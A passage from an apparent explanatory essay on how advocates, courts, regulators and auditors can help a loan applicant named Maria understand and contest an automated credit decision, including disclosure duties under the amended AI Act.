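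Advocates also see more than one case, so an advocate who has handled fifty complaints may notice that none came from people with high incomes and large debts, and ask the lender why. Vredenburgh would accept AI systems as experts for some decisions, as long as people can turn to a human when they appeal.

Courts and regulators can examine information that a company may withhold from applicants. They may need help too. The court in Vienna, for example, had to appoint an expert to work out what the credit agency should disclose. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can request documentation through the authority that supervises the market, which must respond without undue delay.

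An auditor has more skill and access than Maria. But Maria can't judge the quality of the audit, and if the lender pays for it, the auditor may be reluctant to find fault. A regulator could choose the auditors and test them on a model with known faults to see how many they find.

Maria may be the only person involved who knows that she has paid off the car loan. So even if these proxies do most of the understanding for her, the lender still has to show her the figures it used, in a form that lets her recognise when one is wrong.
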